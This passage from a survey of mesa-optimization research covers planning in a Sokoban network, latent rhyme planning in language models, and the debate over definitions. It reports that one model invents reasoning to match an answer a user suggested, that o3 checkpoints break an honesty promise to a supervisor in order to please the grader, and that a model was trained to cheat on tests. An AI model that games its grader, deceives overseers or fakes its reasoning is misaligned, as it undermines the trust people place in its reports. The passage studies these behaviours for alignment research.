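### How much of the play this explains

To test how much the network relies on the path channels, the researchers erased those channels' long-term memory. Before each move, they replaced the channels' contents with what the network would have computed from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered the solve rate by 10.5 percent. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also erased a random set of 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3 percent.

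They then edited individual channels to make the agent take a different move, and measured success over 10,000 moves.

| Channels edited | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The two highest scores are unsurprising, since those channels come just before the output. The score for box movement is more informative because it concerns the plan itself. It is slightly higher than the best-case score for the 2024 box probe, while the score for agent movement is more than twice that of the corresponding probe. The earlier attempt to steer the agent's walking therefore failed partly because of the probe.

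Taufeeque and colleagues also found short-term and long-term path channels, and the kernels that extend routes, in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Most of these networks also showed a clear pattern of competition. The labeling was automatic and less reliable than the manual work on the first network. All of the networks had the same architecture, so a transformer trained on Sokoban might learn something quite different.

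The procedure also works on levels much larger than those in training if the network is modified. The original output stage accepts only the training size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the channels. The network then solved the 20×20 level with the blocked route but failed on a 40×40 version, because activations faded as routes grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by about 1.2 let it extend routes further and solve the 40×40 level. Larger factors could make the activations chaotic. As with the path-finding transformers of Saparov and colleagues, training produced a general procedure, but how far it could search depended on the distances seen in training.

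The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's channels, some of which seem to matter more on difficult levels. They also do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small and apparently irrelevant change to a level can change the plan. These gaps matter because the order in which the agent moves the boxes is often what makes Sokoban hard.

### Whether the network has an objective

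Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". The word "agentic" distinguishes this claim from claims about transformers that fit regressions in context, which they consider hardly agentic. The Sokoban network acts in an environment and pursues an outcome many moves away.

Much of this claim is well supported. The network represents competing routes, chooses between them by a process that the researchers can disrupt, and acts on the result. It works on unfamiliar levels, and nobody trained it to search. There is more evidence of a learned search procedure in this network than in any other discussed so far. It is still uncertain whether the network has an objective in the 2019 sense, meaning a criterion represented inside it that ranks the options.

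The researchers propose that the strength of the path activations acts as a learned value function. Strength builds up along a route that can continue, falls along one that hits a wall, and determines which route the network keeps. They also argue that this value differs from the training reward. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but the path activations do not account for a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because routes grow one square at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first.

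They tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each was two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although the six extra pushes would reduce the reward by at least 0.6. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, the network chose the short one.

On this reading, the network's mesa-objective is roughly to connect each box to a target as soon as possible, however long the route is. The base objective also penalizes length. The two objectives nearly always lead to the same choice on ordinary levels but to different choices in an artificial case, much as Hubinger and colleagues described. The mismatch is harmless here, but the researchers could identify it by studying the mechanism. When they changed the activations, the network's choice also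 changed. Nobody has been able to run this kind of test on Leela.

That test is hard to interpret because the same activations represent both a route and its supposed value. Strengthening them might raise the network's evaluation of the route, or it might only write the route into the plan. The path channels don't allow the two to be separated as they can be in an ordinary chess program, where a programmer can make the program search for something else by replacing the function that scores positions and leaving the move generator alone.

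It is also unclear what the strength of a route measures. It depends on whether the route is blocked, how straight it is and, in a tie, whether it starts by going down or right. If an objective could be defined to include all of these preferences, even an image classifier would have one. The network's actual estimate of future reward does reflect the step penalty, but the researchers think the network probably computes it by counting active squares in the path channels. The estimate therefore seems to be a result of the plan rather than the basis for choosing it.

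Alternatively, the network may run a fixed routine for connecting boxes to targets. Its aims would then follow from kernels that start trails at boxes and targets and stop them at walls. Its indifference to length would be a side effect of how routes grow, rather than part of a goal. This would also explain why the network can fail to take a whole level into account. The 2024 study describes one simple level where the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. A planner that scored complete arrangements of boxes should reject that plan.

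The routine is still flexible, since the network can plan routes to many different places depending on where the board puts the targets. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier FAR AI project that led to the Sokoban research, describes a similar case, in which a network solved mazes by filling in dead ends until only the path between two points remained. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it could connect any two points, but says it is of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because its range of goals was so limited. The Sokoban network's range of goals is wider but still narrow. Moving a target on the board gives it a new destination, but making it prefer long routes, or keep boxes away from targets, would probably require changing the kernels that build the routes.

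Taufeeque and colleagues are somewhat more cautious in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They describe the network as having "sort of a value function" but still call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The value function description is easier to defend. The path activations rank routes, which may satisfy a generous reading of the 2019 definition, but nobody has isolated a criterion that could be changed while leaving the search intact.

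A network of this kind could pursue the wrong goal even without a separate objective, like the maze agent that heads for red objects instead of doors. The network's kernels might have learned to start trails from something that was next to every target in training, rather than from the targets themselves.

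## Planning ahead in language models

A language model's forward pass produces only the next token, but some text seems to need planning. The last word of a rhyming line, for example, has to rhyme and make sense. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could select the last word early and write toward it, much as the Sokoban network marks out a box's route before pushing the box.

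### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons that uses 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable word or concept. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the output, and drew the main connections as an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute rather than Haiku, they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

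Researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their graph of the model's computation traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to pick the word at the last moment. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

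The planned word affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like a" more probable. Steering these features changed the last word only when it was done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made Haiku end the line with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases.

An attribution graph explains only one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder has no features for some words. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why an attention head reads from the line break.

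### When a readable future word counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that decoding upcoming words from a language model with a probe is not enough to show that the model is planning, although some earlier researchers had called this planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model needs no plan to continue the sequence.

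One definition of latent planning requires an internal representation to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write something beforehand that makes this word or concept fit (backward planning). For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has retrieved the answer early without planning by this definition.

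*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a partly automated test. A feature passes if it favors some future token and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the planned one, and prevents the planned token from appearing. If the feature affects the output only just before its token, the model is improvising.

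Gemma-2-2B is a Google model with about two billion parameters. Given the carrot line, the version trained to follow instructions answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. Features that favored "habit" affected the output only at the final step, when cues about the sound and compulsion ("had to grab") came together. Since the model rhymed without any feature passing the test, a good rhyme is weak evidence of planning.

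The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features for "1" were active before the model had written the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The base model, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

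This test may count too much as planning. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, it traced a plan for the "2" in the formula to the word "find" in the instructions. That word seems to come before any mention of tetrahedral numbers, and these models pass information only from earlier positions to later ones. If so, the activation at "find" cannot represent a plan for this formula, and suppressing it must have disrupted something else. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features pass the test even though most of the tokens they favor are unrelated to the task.

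### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen first looked for planning in a simple case. They prompted Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with text such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". They activate other features that promote "an", and the model writes "an" and then "accountant". This meets both conditions, although the plan extends only one word beyond the next word.

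The plan matters more for "an" than for "a", as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a model gives "a" a score of 2 and "an" a score of 0, because "a" is more common in English. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. If the planned word is "accountant" and adds 3 to the score for "an", the probability of "an" rises from 12 to 73 percent. If the planned word is "biologist" and adds 3 to the score for "a" instead, the probability of "a" rises from 88 to 99 percent, but the model would have chosen "a" anyway.

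The experiments showed the same asymmetry. Setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of the correct article almost only when that article was "an". All the models usually got "a" right. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some planning features, but far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely.

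A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" because the two words often occur together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effect was much weaker, so most of it normally passes through other features, such as those that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This explanation is less plausible in another of their tasks, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer is 1. Smaller models could often calculate the answer but failed to use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

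### How far ahead models plan a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen models continue them. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, but it seems to begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, a group of features indicates that the line is almost over and directs attention back to the end of the first line, which retrieves the rhyming sound just before it is needed.

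They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The largest model switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each second line and had the model supply it again, still steering toward the new rhyme. The model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the words it had written under steering, so there was no measurable sign that it had chosen the steered words to lead up to the new rhyme. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

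Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, were much more positive, calling implicit planning universal among the 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 20 pairs of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for the other. When they added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, the model usually produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed.

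Researchers tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the ending. One second line began "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had written this line to prepare for "trick", it should choose a word with that rhyme more often than it does after lines from other couplets. All the models did better than chance. Lines written while a model was steered toward a different rhyme also led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

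The studies disagree partly because their tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme, and even slight preparation would count. Hanna and Ameisen kept promoting the new rhyme while they tested the words before it, which could hide a small contribution from those words. The preparation may also begin late. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads, which usually matter toward the end of the line. Their examples include "in vain" and "sun and rain", which resemble the short phrases in Qwen more than a whole line built around its last word.

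The two studies also measured the choice of article differently. Maar and colleagues steered all 23 models toward different answers to a question and found that the frequencies of "a" and "an" shifted to match. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chose the right article without steering. A small model can be slightly more likely to write "an" when it is correct and still almost always write "a".

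Steering at the last word of the first line, the position that worked in every model, has a further problem. If the line ends in "pain", making the activation there resemble that of a word like "sick" is close to changing the prompt. This would also change the rhyme of a model that does not plan ahead and chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line, by attending to the last word of the first.

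Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word of the first line with the line break that follows it. In the largest models of three families, their probes decoded the coming rhyme at the line break. They then used activation patching, copying activations from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the share of completions that used the other prompt's rhyme after Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

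| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In the others, attention may have copied the rhyme there without any later computation using it. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word became much less effective around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the path through these heads produced the other rhyme in 57 percent of completions, compared with 63 percent for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

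Maar and colleagues had found much the same pattern. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, the latter of which Ma and Rui did not test. The two teams mainly disagree about whether the other models plan or just look back at the rhyme word. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so even their result for Gemma 3 27B is evidence of forward planning but does not show that the model wrote the rest of the line to suit its ending.

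Planning seems to improve with size within a family, but size alone does not explain why a 27-billion-parameter Gemma uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama does not. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training still supplies the correct "an" before asking for the next word, so the mistake does not affect later predictions. Reinforcement learning on the model's own text would make it continue from its mistakes. The strongest models of late 2026 have had much more of this training than most of the models in these studies, so they may plan further ahead.

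### Whether the candidate words compete

Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku was "considering multiple alternatives" for its rhyme. It did represent two candidates at once, and when they suppressed one, it used the other. Nainani and colleagues found something similar in the base version of Gemma. For the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

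These results fit a search among candidates, but they also fit early retrieval of several associated words. In any language model, if something blocks the most likely next word, the second most likely one takes its place. Haiku could be doing the same for a word several tokens away. The sound of "grab it" would activate words that rhyme, the carrot would make "rabbit" stronger than "habit", and the strongest word would shape the line. The model would not have to work out how each possible line would turn out.

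One could still call the strength of each word a score for how well it fits the rhyme and the meaning. The experiment that injected "green" is some evidence against a more deliberate comparison. After a line ending in "light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme. A system that checked its planned word against the rhyme should have rejected "green", although a strong enough injection could overwhelm such a check.

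A better test would leave the candidate features alone and change whatever ranks them. If making the model favor a different quality in a rhyme reversed its preference between "rabbit" and "habit", that would be good evidence that the model has a criterion separate from the candidates. None of these studies has isolated such a criterion. In most of the open models, researchers have found only information about the rhyming sound at the line break, not competing words.

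### Searching in written text

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, show much clearer signs of search. Asked for the factors of 391, such a model might write that 7 and 11 do not divide it, that 13 leaves a remainder of 1, and that 17 works because 17 × 23 = 391. The text contains several candidates, a test of each, and a selection.

Written reasoning steps give a model the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favor mesa-optimization. Within a transformer's forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers. Later positions can use activations from earlier ones, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. A model that writes a thousand tokens before answering can therefore perform up to a thousand times as many successive steps as in a single pass, and each failed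 attempt stays in the text, where it is available to later passes.

This search differs from the one in the Sokoban network because it takes place as the model repeatedly writes text and reads it back. Each forward pass only has to choose a sensible next step, such as proposing a number, checking it or giving up on it. No single pass has to hold several candidates or carry out the whole search. People can follow at least the written part of the process.

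Models may also learn to search from examples in their training data. Human writing contains many worked solutions with false starts, and some researchers train models on search directly. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes models trained on written records of depth-first search and of planning programs, and one trained to use an explicit command for backtracking. Finding search in these models would be no more surprising than finding it in TreeQN, because researchers put it there in both cases. Models rewarded for correct answers through reinforcement learning are more interesting, because no one prescribes their steps. But many smaller reasoning models are trained to imitate text from such models, so their training data also includes examples of backtracking.

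Some experimental models reason without writing, by updating their internal activations over many steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question such a model favored at each step. In 32 percent of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it to the end. In 72 percent of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a switch. The model seems to be correcting a superficial first choice, but it could be doing so either by comparing the answers or by simply accumulating evidence for one of them.

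### Whether the written search drives the answer

When a language model writes "wait, let me check", the check may not affect its answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *First Try Matters*, using eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions from each model on five sets of mathematics problems and used another language model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer.

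More than 90 percent of the passages after a model's first answer only confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. Text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also did more of this checking on easy problems than on hard ones, although one would expect an efficient search to do the opposite.

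Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary language models on solutions that stopped at different points, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on solutions that continued to a sixth candidate answer were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on solutions that stopped at the first. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers rather than more corrections. The models seem to have learned from examples of checking how to solve problems better the first time.

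This study covers only what happens after a model reaches a complete answer. Most of the text in each solution came before that point. This earlier text could contain most of the useful search, since a model could try several approaches and abandon them before it reaches an answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps throughout the reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, asked the model for its final answer at that point, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 95 to 90 percent in the first case and from 60 to 20 percent in the second. The effects are 0.05 and 0.40, so the step's score is 0.225.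 The second test can detect an informative step that the first misses because the earlier steps contain the same information.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scored almost zero (0.005 or less), as did nearly 60 percent of those from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative, and they include some in which the model appears to check its own work. But some of the written reasoning does affect the answer. When they deleted steps from another model's reasoning, accuracy fell quickly if they removed the highest-scoring steps but hardly changed if they removed the lowest-scoring half.

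A step can score low even if it influenced the model's answer. Suppose a model tries 13 as a factor of 391 and rejects it. Changing the remainder from 1 to 2 leaves 13 rejected and the final answer the same, so the step would score close to zero even if ruling out 13 had led the model to try 17. This kind of measure can therefore miss search steps that eliminate candidates. A test for such steps would need to change the verdict on a candidate, for instance by making the text say that 13 had worked.

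In other cases, the model writes steps to fit an answer it already has. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine, so it worked backward from the suggested answer. Its features for 4 and for division by 5 led to 0.8, which it wrote down as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's written reasoning changed to reach that one. This is backward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation of the final answer caused Haiku to write an intermediate step that led to that answer.

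## Whether the findings confirm, revise or bypass the 2019 concept

Researchers have found procedures that resemble gradient descent in small transformers, competing routes in a Sokoban network, and rhymes that a language model chose in advance. People who accept all of these results still disagree about what they mean for the idea of a mesa-optimizer. Some think they confirm that training produces mesa-optimizers. Some think the 2019 definition is too broad in one respect and too rigid in another. Others think the question matters less than it once seemed to, because researchers can study a network's goals without knowing whether it searches.

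### A learned learning algorithm as a mesa-optimizer

The findings arguably confirm the 2019 concept. Hubinger and colleagues counted gradient descent, the process that trains the network, as an optimizer. If the trained network then runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, one optimizer has produced another, which is all the term "mesa-optimizer" requires. People made this argument online when von Oswald and colleagues' paper on in-context gradient descent appeared in 2022, and some called the paper strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice.

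Critics replied that nobody worries about a network that fits a line to some points. Defenders answered that if only power-seeking agents count as optimizers, then the gradient descent that trains networks is not an optimizer either. Skeptics had also argued that training was unlikely to find an internal optimization algorithm, because one would be inefficient or because the inductive biases of training would not favor it. Defenders claimed only that the findings refute this argument by providing an actual example. One can still doubt that training favors optimizers whose objectives concern outcomes in the world.

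A more serious objection concerns the requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented". Without some requirement of this sort, "optimizer" could describe anything, even a bottle cap with its trivial objective. A general program can take any loss, compute its slope and move against it. The attention layer in von Oswald and colleagues' construction contains only a formula for the slope of the squared error, and no part of it computes the squared error itself. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), starting from W = 0, that slope is −10. If the loss were the sum of the absolute errors, each example would contribute only its input times the sign of its error, and the slope would be −1 − 2 = −3. A general program could switch to this loss with a change to one line, but the attention layer would have to be replaced by a different layer.

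The objection is right about the literal wording, but it may be too strict. A programmer who works out the gradient of the squared error on paper and types only the resulting formula into the code has still written gradient descent. The squared error also predicts what the layer will do with new prompts and how repeated steps will converge, so it is not an arbitrary function chosen afterward to fit the layer. An objective that is only implied by the weights is therefore good enough for predicting behavior, but researchers could not find it inside the network and edit it.

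It is also hard to say how changeable an objective has to be, and there may be no clear cutoff. One transformer might minimize squared, absolute or maximum error depending on its prompt. Another might not switch in response to any prompt, but a researcher could make it switch by changing one number in its weights. If the switch required changing thousands of numbers, it would be more natural to say that the researcher had built a new circuit.

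The argument's premise has also weakened since 2022. Ordinary softmax transformers resemble gradient descent on familiar regression problems but depart from it on unfamiliar ones, and there is little evidence of gradient descent in language models. The findings do confirm that training can produce something close to an optimization algorithm when the task practically requires one.

### Fitting data and pursuing outcomes

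A regression objective scores W by how well it matches numbers that are already in the prompt. Nothing the network does can change those numbers, so influencing the world could not improve the score. A program that minimizes (x² − 2)² finds the square root of 2 and is harmless however well it minimizes. Worries about learned optimizers mostly concern systems that score their options by predicted consequences. Money, influence and freedom from interference help achieve almost any outcome, so such a system could seek them whatever its objective.

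People who want to revise the 2019 concept therefore want a narrower term for optimizers of outcomes. Most of the evidence from regression is not about such optimizers. Some defenders of the confirmation reading agreed, and one predicted in the discussion of the 2022 paper that somebody would find an optimizer of outcomes in a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to choose actions from records of earlier behavior. The nearest case so far is probably the Sokoban network, which its investigators called an "agentic" mesa-optimizer, although the outcomes it pursues are all inside a small grid.

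The distinction between fitting and pursuing is clear in these cases but can be unclear in others. Demircan and colleagues found traces in Llama of temporal-difference learning, which improves predictions of future reward. Improving predictions is a kind of data-fitting, but if the rest of the computation uses them to choose actions, the system is pursuing reward.

### Optimization without an optimizer module

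The 2019 definition may also encourage people to look for the wrong kind of structure, such as a search routine that a programmer could point to in a chess engine. A grandmaster with one second to move examines few lines of play, if any, and relies on instincts developed over years of examining lines slowly. With those instincts, the grandmaster can approximate the results of a search without carrying one out. A transformer's forward pass may work in much the same way.

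A transformer cannot send a result back through the same layer, so an algorithm that repeats one step many times needs a separate copy of that step in each layer. A mixture of shortcuts might take up less of the network. If so, optimization would come in degrees, and a network would not become a mesa-optimizer at any single moment in training.

The experiments partly support this prediction. Leela, the chess transformer, uses different mechanisms in different kinds of position and sometimes misses a simple checkmate. The Sokoban network can reuse its layers and has the cleanest procedure found so far. But Saparov and colleagues' path-finding transformer learned to merge sets of reachable vertices in layer after layer, so it stored much the same operation several times. Networks can pack many functions into the same weights, so copies may take up less capacity than the argument assumes. A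 transformer's architecture seems to make clean algorithms harder to learn, but not impossible.

A learned search might also be hard to recognize. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, measure a search by how far it narrows the options, so choosing one option out of 2ᴺ takes N bits of optimization. Much of this narrowing can happen before the system considers any complete option. Suppose a chess player has 1,024 possible plans, of which only 32 deal with a threat to the queen. Noticing the threat supplies 5 of the 10 bits needed to choose a plan. At that stage, the player is searching through threats rather than plans. A researcher who probes a network only for candidate moves could miss this kind of search.

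The warning is fair, since the 2024 study of the Sokoban network missed the competing routes that later work found. However, if search is defined so flexibly that the candidates can be almost anything and the procedure can be spread throughout the network, someone could still claim that a network searches even after it fails every available test.

To find general-purpose search, NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a target separate from the machinery that pursues it. A system that handles many problems must be able to take a new target as input. Even a system with one fixed goal might need this ability if it breaks problems into parts, since each part has its own target. In hand-written programs the target is easy to find. For Monte Carlo tree search it is the function that evaluates positions, and for the route-finding algorithm A* it is the destination's location. Nobody yet knows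 what form the target would take in a learned search, so this is a sensible research program but not yet a usable test.

### Definitions based on behavior

Some researchers would drop the requirement of internal search. Richard Ngo argued that it is unclear what "internal search" means for a network shaped by training through many small local changes. Tom Everitt argued that discussions of inner alignment should include systems that do not search.

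One argument for their position comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that treating something as an agent is reasonable whenever doing so predicts its behavior. A tree acts as though it is trying to catch as much sunlight as possible, and that description is useful whether the tree or the evolution that shaped it did the computing. Likewise, a trained game-playing network may act as though it is maximizing the score, even in new situations, without searching during play.

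An agent's explicit objective can also be a poor guide to its behavior. For example, an agent might use a learned model of its environment to predict the results of different plans, then pick the plan with the highest predicted reward. In unfamiliar surroundings, the model may be wrong, and the agent will then choose plans that do not lead to reward.

The usual reply is that knowing the mechanism at least helps people see what could go wrong. An engineer who knows that the agent relies on a learned model can check where that model fails. Without that knowledge, the engineer can say only that the agent seems to seek reward, not why that description has worked so far or when it will stop working. This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it applies equally to mechanisms that involve no search.

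*Searching for Search* contrasts the 2019 definition with one from Alex Flint, which is based on effects in the world. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the universe moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. The system consists of the agent and its environment. The Sokoban network and its level would qualify, since the boxes usually reach the targets wherever they start, but the regression transformer would not, because nothing outside it moves toward a target.

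Flint's definition captures the dangerous cases better than the 2019 one but cannot simply replace it. An image classifier maps a huge variety of noisy images to a few labels, so its internal computation also converges on a small set of results. NicholasKees and janus point out that this does not seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about. Applying Flint's definition to a network's internal computation would therefore include many harmless systems, while applying it to the network's behavior reveals nothing about how the network chooses.

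### Moving the coin

On the third reading, safety depends on which objective governs a network's behavior on new inputs, and researchers can investigate that directly. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents in this game. Each agent started at the left of the level and had to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In tests with the coin in a random accessible place, the agent could still get through the level, but it would miss the coin and go to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers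 did not intend.

The researchers also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training, and agents that had seen more variety made this mistake less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which fairly little variety was enough. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins throughout the level.

This is essentially the red doors problem from 2019 in a real trained network, and demonstrating it did not require finding a search procedure. The experiment does not establish that the agent has an internal objective of reaching the end, because a habit of running right whenever the way is clear would produce the same behavior. The difference might not matter to someone deciding whether to use the agent, since the agent ignores the coin either way.

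### Changing what a language model believes

The possible goals of a language model are harder to separate, because there is no coin to move. A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training, behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They mention that Marks and colleagues (2025) had similarly taught models about the preferences of reward models and found that the models then acted in line with those preferences.

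Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on about 9,000 invented documents each, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one version of the experiment, the first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then wrote in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

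The test needs a conflict between the two parties. In an early trial without one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required a certain style, and it adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law. It was still trying to please the leadership, but the test made it look as though it cared about European law. When the researchers included the conflict, the method identified the right party for all three models they tested, which they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership.

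They then applied the method to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using versions saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the difference between the two rates in log odds, calculated from the percentages.

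| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as in the 87 percent condition. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. With that belief, the model was honest even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task finished. Good behavior in such a model depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

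The documents may have had other effects, since in the early version both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. But the tests of coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, o3 sided with the grader more as training continued, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

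These experiments reveal a good deal about what the models pursue without requiring a decision about whether any of them is a mesa-optimizer. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for a vocabulary that avoids the question. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside a model that influences its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts, and training can strengthen or weaken that influence. A search procedure and a tendency to consider the grader would both be cognitive patterns. The term fits networks that mix heuristics and search, but it is too broad to help much in identifying the dangerous patterns.

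### Objectives that agree on every test

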